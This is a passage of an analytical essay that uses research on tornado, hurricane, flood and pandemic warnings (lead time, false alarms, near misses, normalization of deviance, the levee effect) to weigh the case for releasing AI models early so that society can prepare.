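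An extra hour may be most useful to people whose preparations take longer. David Rahn, one of the Kansas researchers, told Lynch that county emergency managers could use the time to position equipment, coordinate hospitals and prepare search-and-rescue teams. They could do little of this in 15 minutes.

### Usable time

A simple formula accounts for much of this:

usable time = lead time − (time to notice + time to believe + time to decide)

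The three times in brackets are a short version of the steps from warning to action. A protective action works only if people can complete it within the usable time:

time to complete the action ≤ usable time

A household that gets 13 minutes' warning and needs nine minutes to reach shelter, as the visitors in Oklahoma estimated, has four minutes to notice the warning, believe it and decide what to do. A family with a weather radio that sounds an alarm might manage that. Black and Ashley cite an estimate that such radios, or automated telephone calls, reach about 90% of people within ten minutes, compared with 40% for sirens and 10% for broadcast media. Many households that rely on television will still not have heard the warning when the tornado arrives.

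If everyone instead has 25 minutes of warning, most of the families who had been too slow reach shelter. With 45 minutes, nearly everyone who was ever going to take shelter does so. A longer warning then adds almost nothing, even though nobody does anything foolish with the extra time.

The average also combines people who need different amounts of warning. Mobile homes made up less than 8% of American housing in 2000, yet 42% of tornado deaths between 1985 and 2006 happened in them. Their residents need to get to a sturdier building, which may be a drive away. Fifteen minutes may be too short for that trip and 30 may be enough, but neither helps someone with no sturdy building within reach.

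#### A worked example: clearing a coast

Hurricane evacuations make the threshold easier to see because they take so long. Planners estimate a clearance time, which is how long everyone who is leaving needs to get out of the danger area. It ranges from well under a day in small places to two days or more around some large American cities. Evacuees have to be off the roads before strong winds make driving unsafe, so lead time runs from the first credible forecast to the arrival of those winds.

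Suppose that a large coastal county has a clearance time of about 30 hours, and that six hours pass while officials and residents take in the forecast, believe it and decide to go. The county then needs 36 hours of notice. Accidents and late departures make the clearance time uncertain, so let it follow a bell curve around 30 hours with a standard deviation of four hours. These are invented but realistic numbers, and they give the following results:

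| Lead time | Usable time | Chance that everyone gets out in time | Gain from the last six hours of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 0.1% | almost none |
| 30 hours | 24 hours | 7% | 7 points |
| 36 hours | 30 hours | 50% | 43 points |
| 42 hours | 36 hours | 93% | 43 points |
| 48 hours | 42 hours | 99.9% | 7 points |
| 54 hours | 48 hours | nearly 100% | almost none |

Six more hours of warning help a county a great deal if it already has 30 or 36 hours, but hardly at all if it has 48 or, by this measure, 18.

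That last result is too harsh, because an incomplete evacuation still saves the people who got away. If 300,000 people must leave and the roads carry 10,000 an hour, each hour of warning between the sixth and the thirty-sixth gets another 10,000 out. On this measure, warning time outside that range adds nothing. The truth probably lies between the two versions, since people stuck in traffic when the storm arrives may be worse off than if they had stayed at home.

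Both versions show that a county can gain time without a better forecast. Cutting officials' deliberation from six hours to three, for example by agreeing beforehand which forecast will trigger an order, has the same effect as three more hours of notice. Opening inbound lanes to outbound traffic shortens the clearance time. A county that does both could be safer with 30 hours of notice than a slower neighbour with 36.

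### Bangladesh and Texas

Bangladesh is the best-known country to have done this on a large scale. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) gives the death tolls of three severe cyclones as an estimated 300,000 in 1970, 138,866 in 1991 and 4,234 in 2007. Other estimates for 1970 reach 500,000.

Lack of notice does not explain the toll in 1970. By one estimate about 90% of people in the area knew that a cyclone was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in a strong building. There were hardly any to go to. The country had just 42 cyclone shelters that year, according to RedR UK, a charity that trains relief workers, and more than 12,000 half a century later. (A count from 2020 gives 5,500, probably because it leaves out schools and other public buildings that can serve as shelters.)

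The government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent also built up a volunteer corps, which had 55,000 members by 2020. The volunteers spread warnings through the villages and help people reach the shelters. When Cyclone Amphan struck in May 2020, more than two million people evacuated and 26 died.

In the formula, a volunteer at the door shortens the time people take to notice and believe a warning, and a shelter within walking distance shortens the time they need to complete the action. So a day's notice, which was nearly useless to a family on a low island in 1970, could save a family there in 2007.

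It is harder to say how much of the fall in deaths comes from shelters and volunteers. Cyclones differ a great deal, and one in 1985 killed about 11,000 people, far fewer than the one in 1991. But RedR UK describes the 2007 storm as the most powerful to hit the country since 1991, so a difference in storm strength is unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold drop in deaths. Forecasts also improved, and PreventionWeb also credits better schooling, health care and sanitation, and a fall in poverty. Capacity in the broad sense, including people's health and income, probably accounts for most of the drop.

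The flood in the Texas Hill Country in July 2025 shows that a rich country can waste several hours of notice. The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July, a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 the next morning, and a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert, at 4:03. It later made a preliminary estimate that its warnings had given more than three hours of lead time. Before dawn the Guadalupe River rose about eight metres in 45 minutes. The floods killed more than 130 people, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

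Many of the victims needed to walk uphill, which takes minutes, but the delay was in noticing the danger. The warnings came while most people were asleep, and mobile coverage along the river was patchy. Kerr County had discussed a siren system for years but had not found the money for one. Downstream in the town of Comfort, the volunteer fire department sounded its sirens and nobody died, though the water also arrived there later in the morning, when people were awake and had news from upriver. Still, buying a few sirens might have given Kerr County more usable time than another three hours of forecast lead time.

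Bangladesh and Texas differ in the hazards they face, their wealth and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capacity. The comparison does show that the length of a warning doesn't reliably predict how many people it will save.

### What a month of notice is worth

The 15-minute figure does not carry over to AI. The benefit of a tornado warning levels off at that point because people can do little more than take cover at such short notice, and taking cover is quick. Years of notice allow much slower measures. Bangladesh built its shelters in the decades between cyclones, and no forecast of a single storm could have given it enough time. Supporters of early release can fairly reply that they have this longer kind of notice in mind.

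The condition that an action must be completed in time also applies to AI. Suppose that a model release leaves a hospital system seven months of usable time before a dangerous capability arrives. A measure that takes three months will be ready, but one that takes nine months or three years will not. Two more months of notice would allow the nine-month measure to be finished in time and make no difference to the other two. Deciding two months faster would have the same effect.

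The value of a month's notice depends on what people can finish with it that they could not have finished without it. To show that an extra six months benefited society, a developer would have to name someone who needed the time and say what they completed.

Unlike with a hurricane, nobody knows when a given AI capability will arrive, so nobody can tell in advance whether there is enough time to finish a given measure. This favours longer notice, because any extra month might be the one that lets people finish a measure already under way. The expected value of that month is the benefit of the measure multiplied by the chance that the extra month determines whether it is finished. Over many measures and many possible dates, that could add up to a good deal. The extra month adds nothing for a measure that nobody has started and that nobody will start because of it.

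## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Anyone who warns of a disaster years ahead will probably have to repeat the warning, and people may stop listening before the disaster arrives. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) quotes a resident in the path of Hurricane Sandy, which killed 285 people in 2012: "I'm afraid people will tune out because of all the false alarms before".

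A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that does not arrive. The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Researchers have looked for it mainly in American tornado warnings because about three in four are false alarms, which should make any large effect visible.

### Signs of a cry-wolf effect

Simmons and Sutter, the economists who compared tornado deaths with lead times, also compared deaths with false alarms in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The ratio varies across the United States, so they could estimate its effect on casualties from 1986 to 2004. Where it was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Simmons sees merit in forecasters' decision to wait for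 stronger evidence before they warn, even though they miss more tornadoes as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people whether they had acted to protect themselves, which casualty records can't show. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 people in 17 counties, each within about a month of a tornado or a warning. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. They estimate that when this share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a person taking any protective action were about 18% lower.

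The people interviewed hardly noticed the false alarms. When asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. The actual share of false alarms in an area did not predict how frequent people thought they were, and this perception did not predict what people did.

People may learn to ignore warnings without keeping count of false alarms. But the result could also reflect other differences between places like the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, because the 804 people lived in only 17 counties and the false alarm ratio could take at most 17 values. Trainor and colleagues also got responses from only 11% of the households they tried to reach. They urge "significant caution" themselves, which seems right.

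Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) suggest in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that false alarms make people less likely to respond because they reduce trust. They surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust. Unlike Trainor and colleagues, they found that people's views of the system's accuracy partly reflected its actual record.

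#### An experiment with road salt

An experiment can control how many false alarms people experience, which a survey can't. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, which brought a $5,000 penalty. The students got advice from a computer aid each night, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how high the chance of frost had to be before it recommended salt.

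| Chance of frost at which the aid recommended salt | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night of always obeying | Students' trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $963 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $920 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $963 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,138 | 2.76 |

Students trusted and followed the aid less at the 10% setting than at the 20% setting. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and that they called the effect moderate.

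Cutting false alarms further by moving from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of decisions. At 40%, the aid missed most of the frosts, and students followed it no more than if it had given no advice. They still trusted it slightly more than the other versions, even though following it cost more than salting the roads every night, so trust is a poor measure of how well a warning system works.

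Telling students the chance of frost alongside the advice improved both their decisions and their compliance, and it worked better than changing the number of false alarms.

### Signs that people shrug false alarms off

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both went ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach less than two weeks after Fran (*Crying Wolf*, Dow 1998). The share who evacuated rose from about 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, whereas a cry-wolf effect would have lowered it. About three-quarters made the same choice both times.

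Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect, and one false alarm is a limited test. The reasons people gave are stronger evidence. When asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would not leave, but only a few of them gave the recent false alarms as a reason. Most thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else.

Dow and Cutter concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role in people's decisions, but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Residents were more than twice as likely to name the Weather Channel as their most reliable source as to name the governor's office. People kept evacuating because they were judging the storm for themselves.

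Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) ran four online surveys with more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, but the real figure was about 87%. As in the telephone survey, the real false-alarm ratio was unrelated to the perceived one. Unlike in that survey, the real ratio also did not predict whether people had acted on a warning.

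Lim and colleagues also asked how people feel when a tornado doesn't come after a warning. Relief and gratitude rose most, and anger barely changed. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% said it made them more critical, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. The 58% figure is probably too high, because people like to describe themselves as sensible.

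### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because some measured deaths and others measured remembered actions, intentions or trust. The South Carolina interviews show that trust in officials can fall without a drop in evacuation. In nearly every study that asked people to estimate the false alarm rate, their estimates were far too low, so a survey of perceptions is weak evidence about the effect of the real rate.

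The range of false alarm rates also matters. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false. If almost everyone hears mostly false alarms, there may be little effect to detect by comparing places. The road salt experiment also suggests that the range matters, since a small change in the rate made a difference only when the rate was already high.

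Alternatively, the burden of responding may matter more than the number of false alarms. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes in a hallway, while evacuating can mean days away, lost wages and a hotel bill. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a 2020 review, collects reports of "evacuation fatigue" after repeated false alarms for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. It suggests that some of this may be real tiredness, because carrying out a survival plan is exhausting. People could therefore still believe the warnings but be too tired to evacuate again.

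People may also forgive a false alarm if they know why it happened, as PrepareCenter plausibly suggests. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, while 35% described a warning given without good reason. However, these definitions did not predict who took shelter, so the evidence that explanations change behaviour is weak.

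The evidence for stating the odds beforehand is better. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some students saw the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both. Those who saw only a recommendation were more prone to the cry-wolf effect, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the "false certainty" of such advice. Showing both kept most of the benefits of each. Describing how the recommendations were calculated did not give the same benefit as showing the probabilities.

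On balance, false alarms probably do make people moderately less likely to respond to later warnings. The effect seems largest when false alarms are very frequent, responding is burdensome and the warning sounds more certain than it is. None of the studies shows people ignoring warnings altogether.

### When a good warning is usually wrong

A warning system can only reduce false alarms by missing more disasters or by getting better information. To decide how many false alarms are acceptable, forecasters and economists use the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of a protective action, L the loss it would avoid if the hazard came, and p the probability of the hazard. Then:

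cost of acting = C

expected cost of not acting = p × L

Acting is worthwhile when C is smaller than p × L, or in other words when:

p > C ÷ L

In the road salt game, C ÷ L was $1,000 ÷ $5,000, or 20%, so following the recommendations cost the least at the 20% setting, even though nearly two-thirds of that setting's recommendations turned out to be unnecessary.

The threshold can be far lower for rare disasters. Suppose a town lies below an ageing dam. Evacuating costs $5 million and avoids a loss of $500 million if the dam fails. C ÷ L is 1%, so the town should evacuate whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. Suppose also that engineers raise the alarm when they correctly estimate a 2% chance of failure. Over 50 alarms, the town spends $250 million on evacuations and, on average, avoids one loss of $500 million. That leaves it $250 million better off, even though 49 of the 50 evacuations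 were unnecessary.

The townspeople will have trouble recognising how good their engineers are. Each alarm has a 98% chance of being false, so the chance that the first ten are all false is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Most people would stop believing the engineers well before the tenth false alarm, but someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the engineers were right and that their alarms meant nothing should still give them a 45% chance of being right after all ten.

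A cry-wolf effect changes the sum. If each false alarm also does damage D, by making people slower to respond next time, the threshold rises to:

p > (C + D) ÷ (L + D)

If D is $5 million, the town's threshold rises from 1% to just under 2%, and the engineers' alarms are barely worth acting on. So a moderate cry-wolf effect is a reason to warn somewhat less often, or to ask for something cheaper than a full evacuation, but hardly ever a reason to wait until disaster is likely.

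Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies similar reasoning to the body. Anxiety, pain and vomiting do much less harm than being eaten or poisoned, so a well-adjusted body produces them far more often than it needs to. For the same reason, people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast.

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how much people would pay for warnings of varying quality. The results best fitted a rule of thumb in which people treat a false alarm and a missed disaster as the same kind of mistake. People may judge false alarms less harshly in hindsight. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a volcano in Guadeloupe, justified even though the eruption that officials feared did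 not come. The failures to warn of eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and at Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

#### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan has a public warning system for probabilities this low. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, at the edge of the Nankai Trough, where the government expects a catastrophic earthquake at some point. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that such an earthquake was more likely than usual. The chance of one within a week was about one in several hundred, compared with roughly one in a thousand in an ordinary week.

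The government asked people to carry on with daily life while checking their supplies and escape routes, but many did more. Shoppers cleared bottled water from the shelves, travellers cancelled hotel bookings, railways slowed some trains, and the resort of Shirahama closed its beaches in peak summer season. The advisory ended after a week without the great earthquake.

In December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori led to the first such advisory for the north-eastern coast, under a separate system. This time the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week was about one in 100. Officials again asked people to go about their lives but be ready to leave at once. No earthquake that large followed that week. The system is based on what happened in March 2011, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off the same coast two days before the magnitude 9 disaster.

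Neither advisory should be called wrong, because an agency that gives accurate one-in-100 warnings will see about 99 of every 100 expire without the event they warned of. The cost-loss rule also explains why the official advice was so mild. At odds of one in 300, a precaution is worth taking only if it would avoid a loss at least 300 times as large as the expense or trouble of taking it. Putting shoes and a torch by the bed easily meets that test. Closing a beach in August may meet it if swimmers could not outrun the tsunami, but a resort that had to do so every summer would soon want the danger to be more likely before closing again.

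### Warnings about AI that have not come true

Many people have heard that AI is about to do something terrible, then seen nothing terrible happen. Some conclude that the warnings were advertising. Six Pixels' *"Too Dangerous To Release" Is Becoming The New AI Marketing Strategy*, a post by a marketing commentator, makes this case about Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public while giving selected partners access through Project Glasswing. The post argues that calling a model too dangerous to release signals both responsibility and power, in a market where every large company wants to prove that its own model matters most. It also acknowledges that there may be "real substance" behind the claim.

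According to the post, OpenAI said that an early language model could be "an extinction-level moment". If this refers to GPT-2, the company warned only of misuse such as spam and fake news. Warnings can seem much more foolish later because people remember them as more extreme than they were.

The charge of marketing still has some force, since a company can make money from restricted access too. But a company with a commercial motive can still be right that its model is dangerous, and outsiders can check some of what the model can do. If a company says its model has found serious flaws in widely used software, the maintainers of that software can examine the flaws. Such checks don't settle everything, and people dispute the results of Project Glasswing, but they provide better evidence than guesses about motive.

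When a predicted harm has not arrived, the warning may have been a false alarm, the harm may be late, or people may have averted it by preparing. The harm is absent in all three cases, so it helps to ask what else should be true in each.

- *False alarm.* The capability is widely available, people with a motive have had time to misuse it, defences are no better than before, and the harm still hasn't appeared.
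- *Late hazard.* Something necessary is still missing, such as a capability or cheap access to it, and it is getting closer. Smaller versions of the harm may already be turning up. The forecaster ought to say what is missing and by when it should arrive, or "late" will excuse any failed prediction.
- *Averted hazard.* Someone can name the protective action and show that it was in place in time. There are records of attempts that it stopped, or the harm has struck people who did not take it.

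When a predicted harm doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether preparation prevented it. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about how much the repairs helped, partly because some places that did much less also had few serious failures.

The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm for that model but an early warning for language models in general, since people later tried to produce spam with GPT-3.

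If a company holds back a model that finds software flaws, the outcome would be harder to interpret. If defenders patch the flaws and no wave of attacks follows, the public will think the company's warning was wrong. Showing that patching averted the attacks would require evidence that the flaws were real and usable, that defenders fixed them before attackers had similar tools, and that organisations which were slow to patch suffered more. Without such evidence, the lack of attacks would give little support to either the company or its critics.

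A warning can be justified even if the threat never arrives. The forum post *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes a boy who warns only that a wolf might come, so an empty field the next morning does not prove him wrong. But such warnings are hard to test. If each warning gives a 5% chance and the warnings are independent, about 59 in a row would have to pass without a wolf before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Developers do not release 59 independent frontier models, and nobody should want to test a forecast of catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens.

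To be believed, AI warnings therefore have to rest mostly on evidence that comes before the disaster, such as tests of what a model can do. "Too dangerous to release" is a flat recommendation, the kind that fared worst after false alarms in Bolton and Katok's game. A developer would risk less credibility by naming the harm, giving a rough probability and a time frame, and saying what it would expect to see if the warning were wrong.

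## Does experience of milder events prepare people for worse ones?

The case for early release assumes that people who live with weak AI systems, and deal with the small problems these cause, will cope better with strong ones. Experience sometimes prepares people in this way, but it can also convince them that nothing bad will happen.

### Luck that looks like safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested what people learn from near misses in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In their first experiment, people decided whether to buy flood insurance. Those with a history of narrowly escaping flood damage bought less insurance, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster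 near misses can produce sense of security*. This was true of specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public.

In the second experiment, people decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Dillon and colleagues varied the probability of damage, and a near miss still made people less willing to leave. This is hard to defend as sensible updating, because someone who already knows the odds learns little from having been lucky.

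The same researchers then found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people who saw past near misses as disasters that did not occur made riskier choices, while those who saw them as disasters that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. So a homeowner whose house survives a storm may relax, but a reminder of how close the storm came to destroying it can have the opposite effect.

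Dillon (*Close encounters*) suggests that near misses change people's estimates of a hazard's severity more than their estimates of its likelihood. Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) add that a near miss without visible damage makes people more optimistic in general, and therefore less likely to protect themselves.

All these people were making choices about imagined hazards. The evidence from real near misses is more mixed. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Floridians as the hurricane approached in 2019, and then 255 of them again some months after it missed the state. Those 255 had become less worried about flooding, but almost anyone worries less once a storm has gone. Because there was no survey from before Dorian, the study can't show whether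 they ended up less worried than they were before the storm.

Some people become more careful after a real near miss. Homes in the flood zones of Lee County, Florida, lost value after Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed the county in 1992, which suggests that buyers became more wary. The Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St. Louis examined the finances of people a tornado had barely missed. Those with plenty of unused credit reacted more strongly than those near their credit limit, perhaps because they could afford to.

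The company that built an AI model is often the first to describe a near miss involving it. If its staff catch someone using the model to plan an attack, they can truthfully report that the safeguards worked. They could also report how far the person got before anyone noticed. Dillon's results suggest that the second account would do more to make other people prepare.

### Warnings that come after a safe start

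With public release, people also use a product safely for months or years before they get serious warnings about it. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008), the order of experience and warnings made a large difference.

Students chose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents, and the other nearly always paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 on each press. Half the students learned about the possible loss before they started, and the others learned about it after 50 rounds. Everyone therefore had the same warning for the second half, and those who got it late also learned that the risk had been there from the start.

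In one version, students could see what both buttons paid in every round, so the two groups had seen the same results by the halfway point. In the second half, students warned late still chose the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% of those warned early. Barron and colleagues had excluded the few people who saw the $15 loss, which might have distorted the comparison, so they ran another version in which any loss came at the end and they could keep everyone. The figures were then 71% and 46%. Habit explained part of the gap, but most of it came from people giving less weight to a late warning.

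Patients may behave the same way. When American regulators put a severe warning on the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among existing ones. But the existing patients may have had better reasons to stay on it.

The students who kept pressing the risky button were choosing reasonably, since it paid slightly more on average even after allowing for the loss. Other psychologists have found that a warning label had the same effect however much experience people had before it appeared. Still, if early warnings do work better for AI, a developer should explain a model's dangers at launch or earlier, because someone who has used chatbots every day for three years without trouble will probably be harder to convince.

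### Getting used to damage

People in organisations can become complacent even when their job is to look for danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a warning sign or a growing hazard as ordinary because nothing bad has followed so far.

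Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with similar damage, the engineers took this as a sign that they understood the problem. When the damage got worse, they analysed it again and widened the range they considered acceptable.

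Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, which had allowed each small step, although many people blamed them for breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying because the forecast was about 12°C colder than for any earlier launch. They could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them.

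The shuttle's record was much less reassuring than it looked. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Before *Challenger* was lost, shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. The chance of such a run is:

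- if the managers were right: 0.99999^24, or about 99.98%
- if the engineers were right: 0.99^24, or about 79%

A run of 24 safe flights was likely under either view, so it did little to show which was correct. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should have given the managers only a 56% chance of being right after those flights, before counting the burnt rings, which were evidence for the engineers.

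NASA continued to treat recurring problems as routine even after one disaster. Foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the spacecraft on flight after flight, and staff came to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

Two dozen AI releases without a catastrophe are good evidence against a one-in-five chance of catastrophe per release, but very weak evidence against a one-in-100 chance. The evidence is weaker still if the next model is much more capable than earlier ones, just as Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than earlier shuttle launches.

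### The levee effect

People sometimes become complacent because they don't experience milder events. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences can increase flood damage, an idea now known as the levee effect. A levee keeps out the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger, so they build more behind it, and a flood too big for the levee then does more damage.

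Suppose a river floods a valley once every ten years on average and does $10 million of damage each time, or an average of $1 million a year. A levee reduces the frequency to one flood every 100 years. If people then build so much in the valley that a flood would cost $200 million, the average loss is $2 million a year, twice what it was before the levee.

In New Orleans, for example, the government built stronger levees after Hurricane Betsy flooded much of the city in 1965, and developers built houses on low ground behind them. When the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80% of the city flooded. It is hard to say how much of the damage the levees caused, because some of those houses would probably have been built without them. Building on land behind a levee can also be worth the risk.

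AI developers could produce a levee effect when they find the common, minor failures after a release and train most of them away. If rarer and more serious failures remain, users will see a system that hardly ever goes wrong and will trust it with more important work. That would leave everyone else more exposed to the serious failures, even though developers had learned from the release.

### Why worry often leads nowhere

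Even people whose experience leaves them properly worried may not prepare. *The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides. Personal experience and trust in authorities had the strongest effects on how much risk people perceived, but perceiving a high risk did not reliably lead people to prepare.

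Wachinger and colleagues offer three explanations. Some people understand the danger but think the benefits of, say, a house beside a river are worth it. Others believe that protecting them is somebody else's job, especially if they trust the authorities to do it well. Some would like to act but lack the money, knowledge or physical ability.

All three could apply to a worried chatbot user. The chatbot saves them an hour a day, dealing with its dangers seems like a job for governments and companies, and there is no obvious precaution to take at home. More experience with chatbots would not change much for this user, but it is more useful to an institution with the power to act on it.

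### What South Korea did after MERS

South Korea is probably the best example of a country that used a small outbreak to prepare for a large one. In 2015 a single traveller brought in MERS, a coronavirus that kills a large share of people diagnosed with it. It infected 186 people there and killed 38. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports that superspreaders accounted for 83% of transmission and the country lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue.

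The outbreak revealed weaknesses, including a shortage of testing. At first the national disease agency did every test itself. It brought in 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. By then the virus had spread through several hospitals, and the lack of laboratories may have delayed diagnoses.

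According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, the main finding of the health ministry's 2016 review was that officials had ended the outbreak without a new drug or vaccine, by tracing contacts, isolating patients and quarantining people who had been exposed. That made fast diagnosis essential, since one undiagnosed patient could infect dozens of people. The National Assembly passed a law on disclosing information during epidemics, and the government gained the power to approve test kits quickly in an emergency. Other reforms dealt with emergency rooms, infection control in hospitals and compensation for hospitals' losses.

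South Korea used this system when COVID-19 arrived. It approved its first commercial test in early February 2020, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, before the virus had spread widely there. The country could soon test more than 20,000 people a day and had 633 testing sites. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* attributes how quickly companies developed the kits to the changes made after MERS.

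The preparations were designed for a virus that spread in hospitals, so lawmakers had to write rules for social distancing and support for vulnerable people during the pandemic, as *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* describes. Many Korean experts thought the country had done too little, because it had not built the specialised hospitals it needed or made the disease agency independent of the health ministry. Some of the early success also had nothing to do with MERS, because many Koreans already wore masks against air pollution.

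#### The mild pandemic of 2009

*Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* judges that South Korea also handled two outbreaks before MERS poorly, SARS and the 2009 H1N1 influenza. H1N1 spread across the world within months and was mild for most people who caught it, but it killed perhaps 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, according to a later estimate.

Several governments concluded that they had overreacted to the 2009 pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about six million people, and critics ridiculed the health minister for wasting money. France's stock of masks fell from well over a billion in 2009 to little more than 100 million by early 2020. The United States handed out much of its national reserve of medical masks during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced it. In 2011, however, an expert review committee told the World Health Organization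 that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

MERS led to more preparation than H1N1, even though H1N1 infected far more people. MERS was frightening, and it exposed failures that South Korean officials could identify and had the authority to fix, such as a shortage of laboratories. The public also blamed them for doing too little, unlike the French minister, who was blamed for doing too much. South Korea was also lucky that COVID-19 arrived less than five years later, while people still remembered MERS, and that it was another coronavirus, so much of the new system suited it.

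We can't tell from one country's history which of these conditions mattered most. But a series of AI releases that cause little visible harm looks more like the 2009 flu pandemic than like MERS. After such releases, people who prepare for something worse may look foolish for a while, and nobody has a clear list of failures to fix.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, took the disappointment as a sign that predictions of a rapid AI takeoff had been wrong. Some commentators thought this false sense of security might be the most serious result of the launch. They argued that governments had come to take AGI seriously because of GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that a poorly received launch could undo much of that progress.

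AI kept improving quickly after GPT-5, so anyone who found the launch reassuring was mistaken. It is less clear whether the launch changed any policy. Sacks already opposed strict regulation, and the White House had published its plan to speed up American AI development in July, before the launch. The launch may only have given Sacks another argument.

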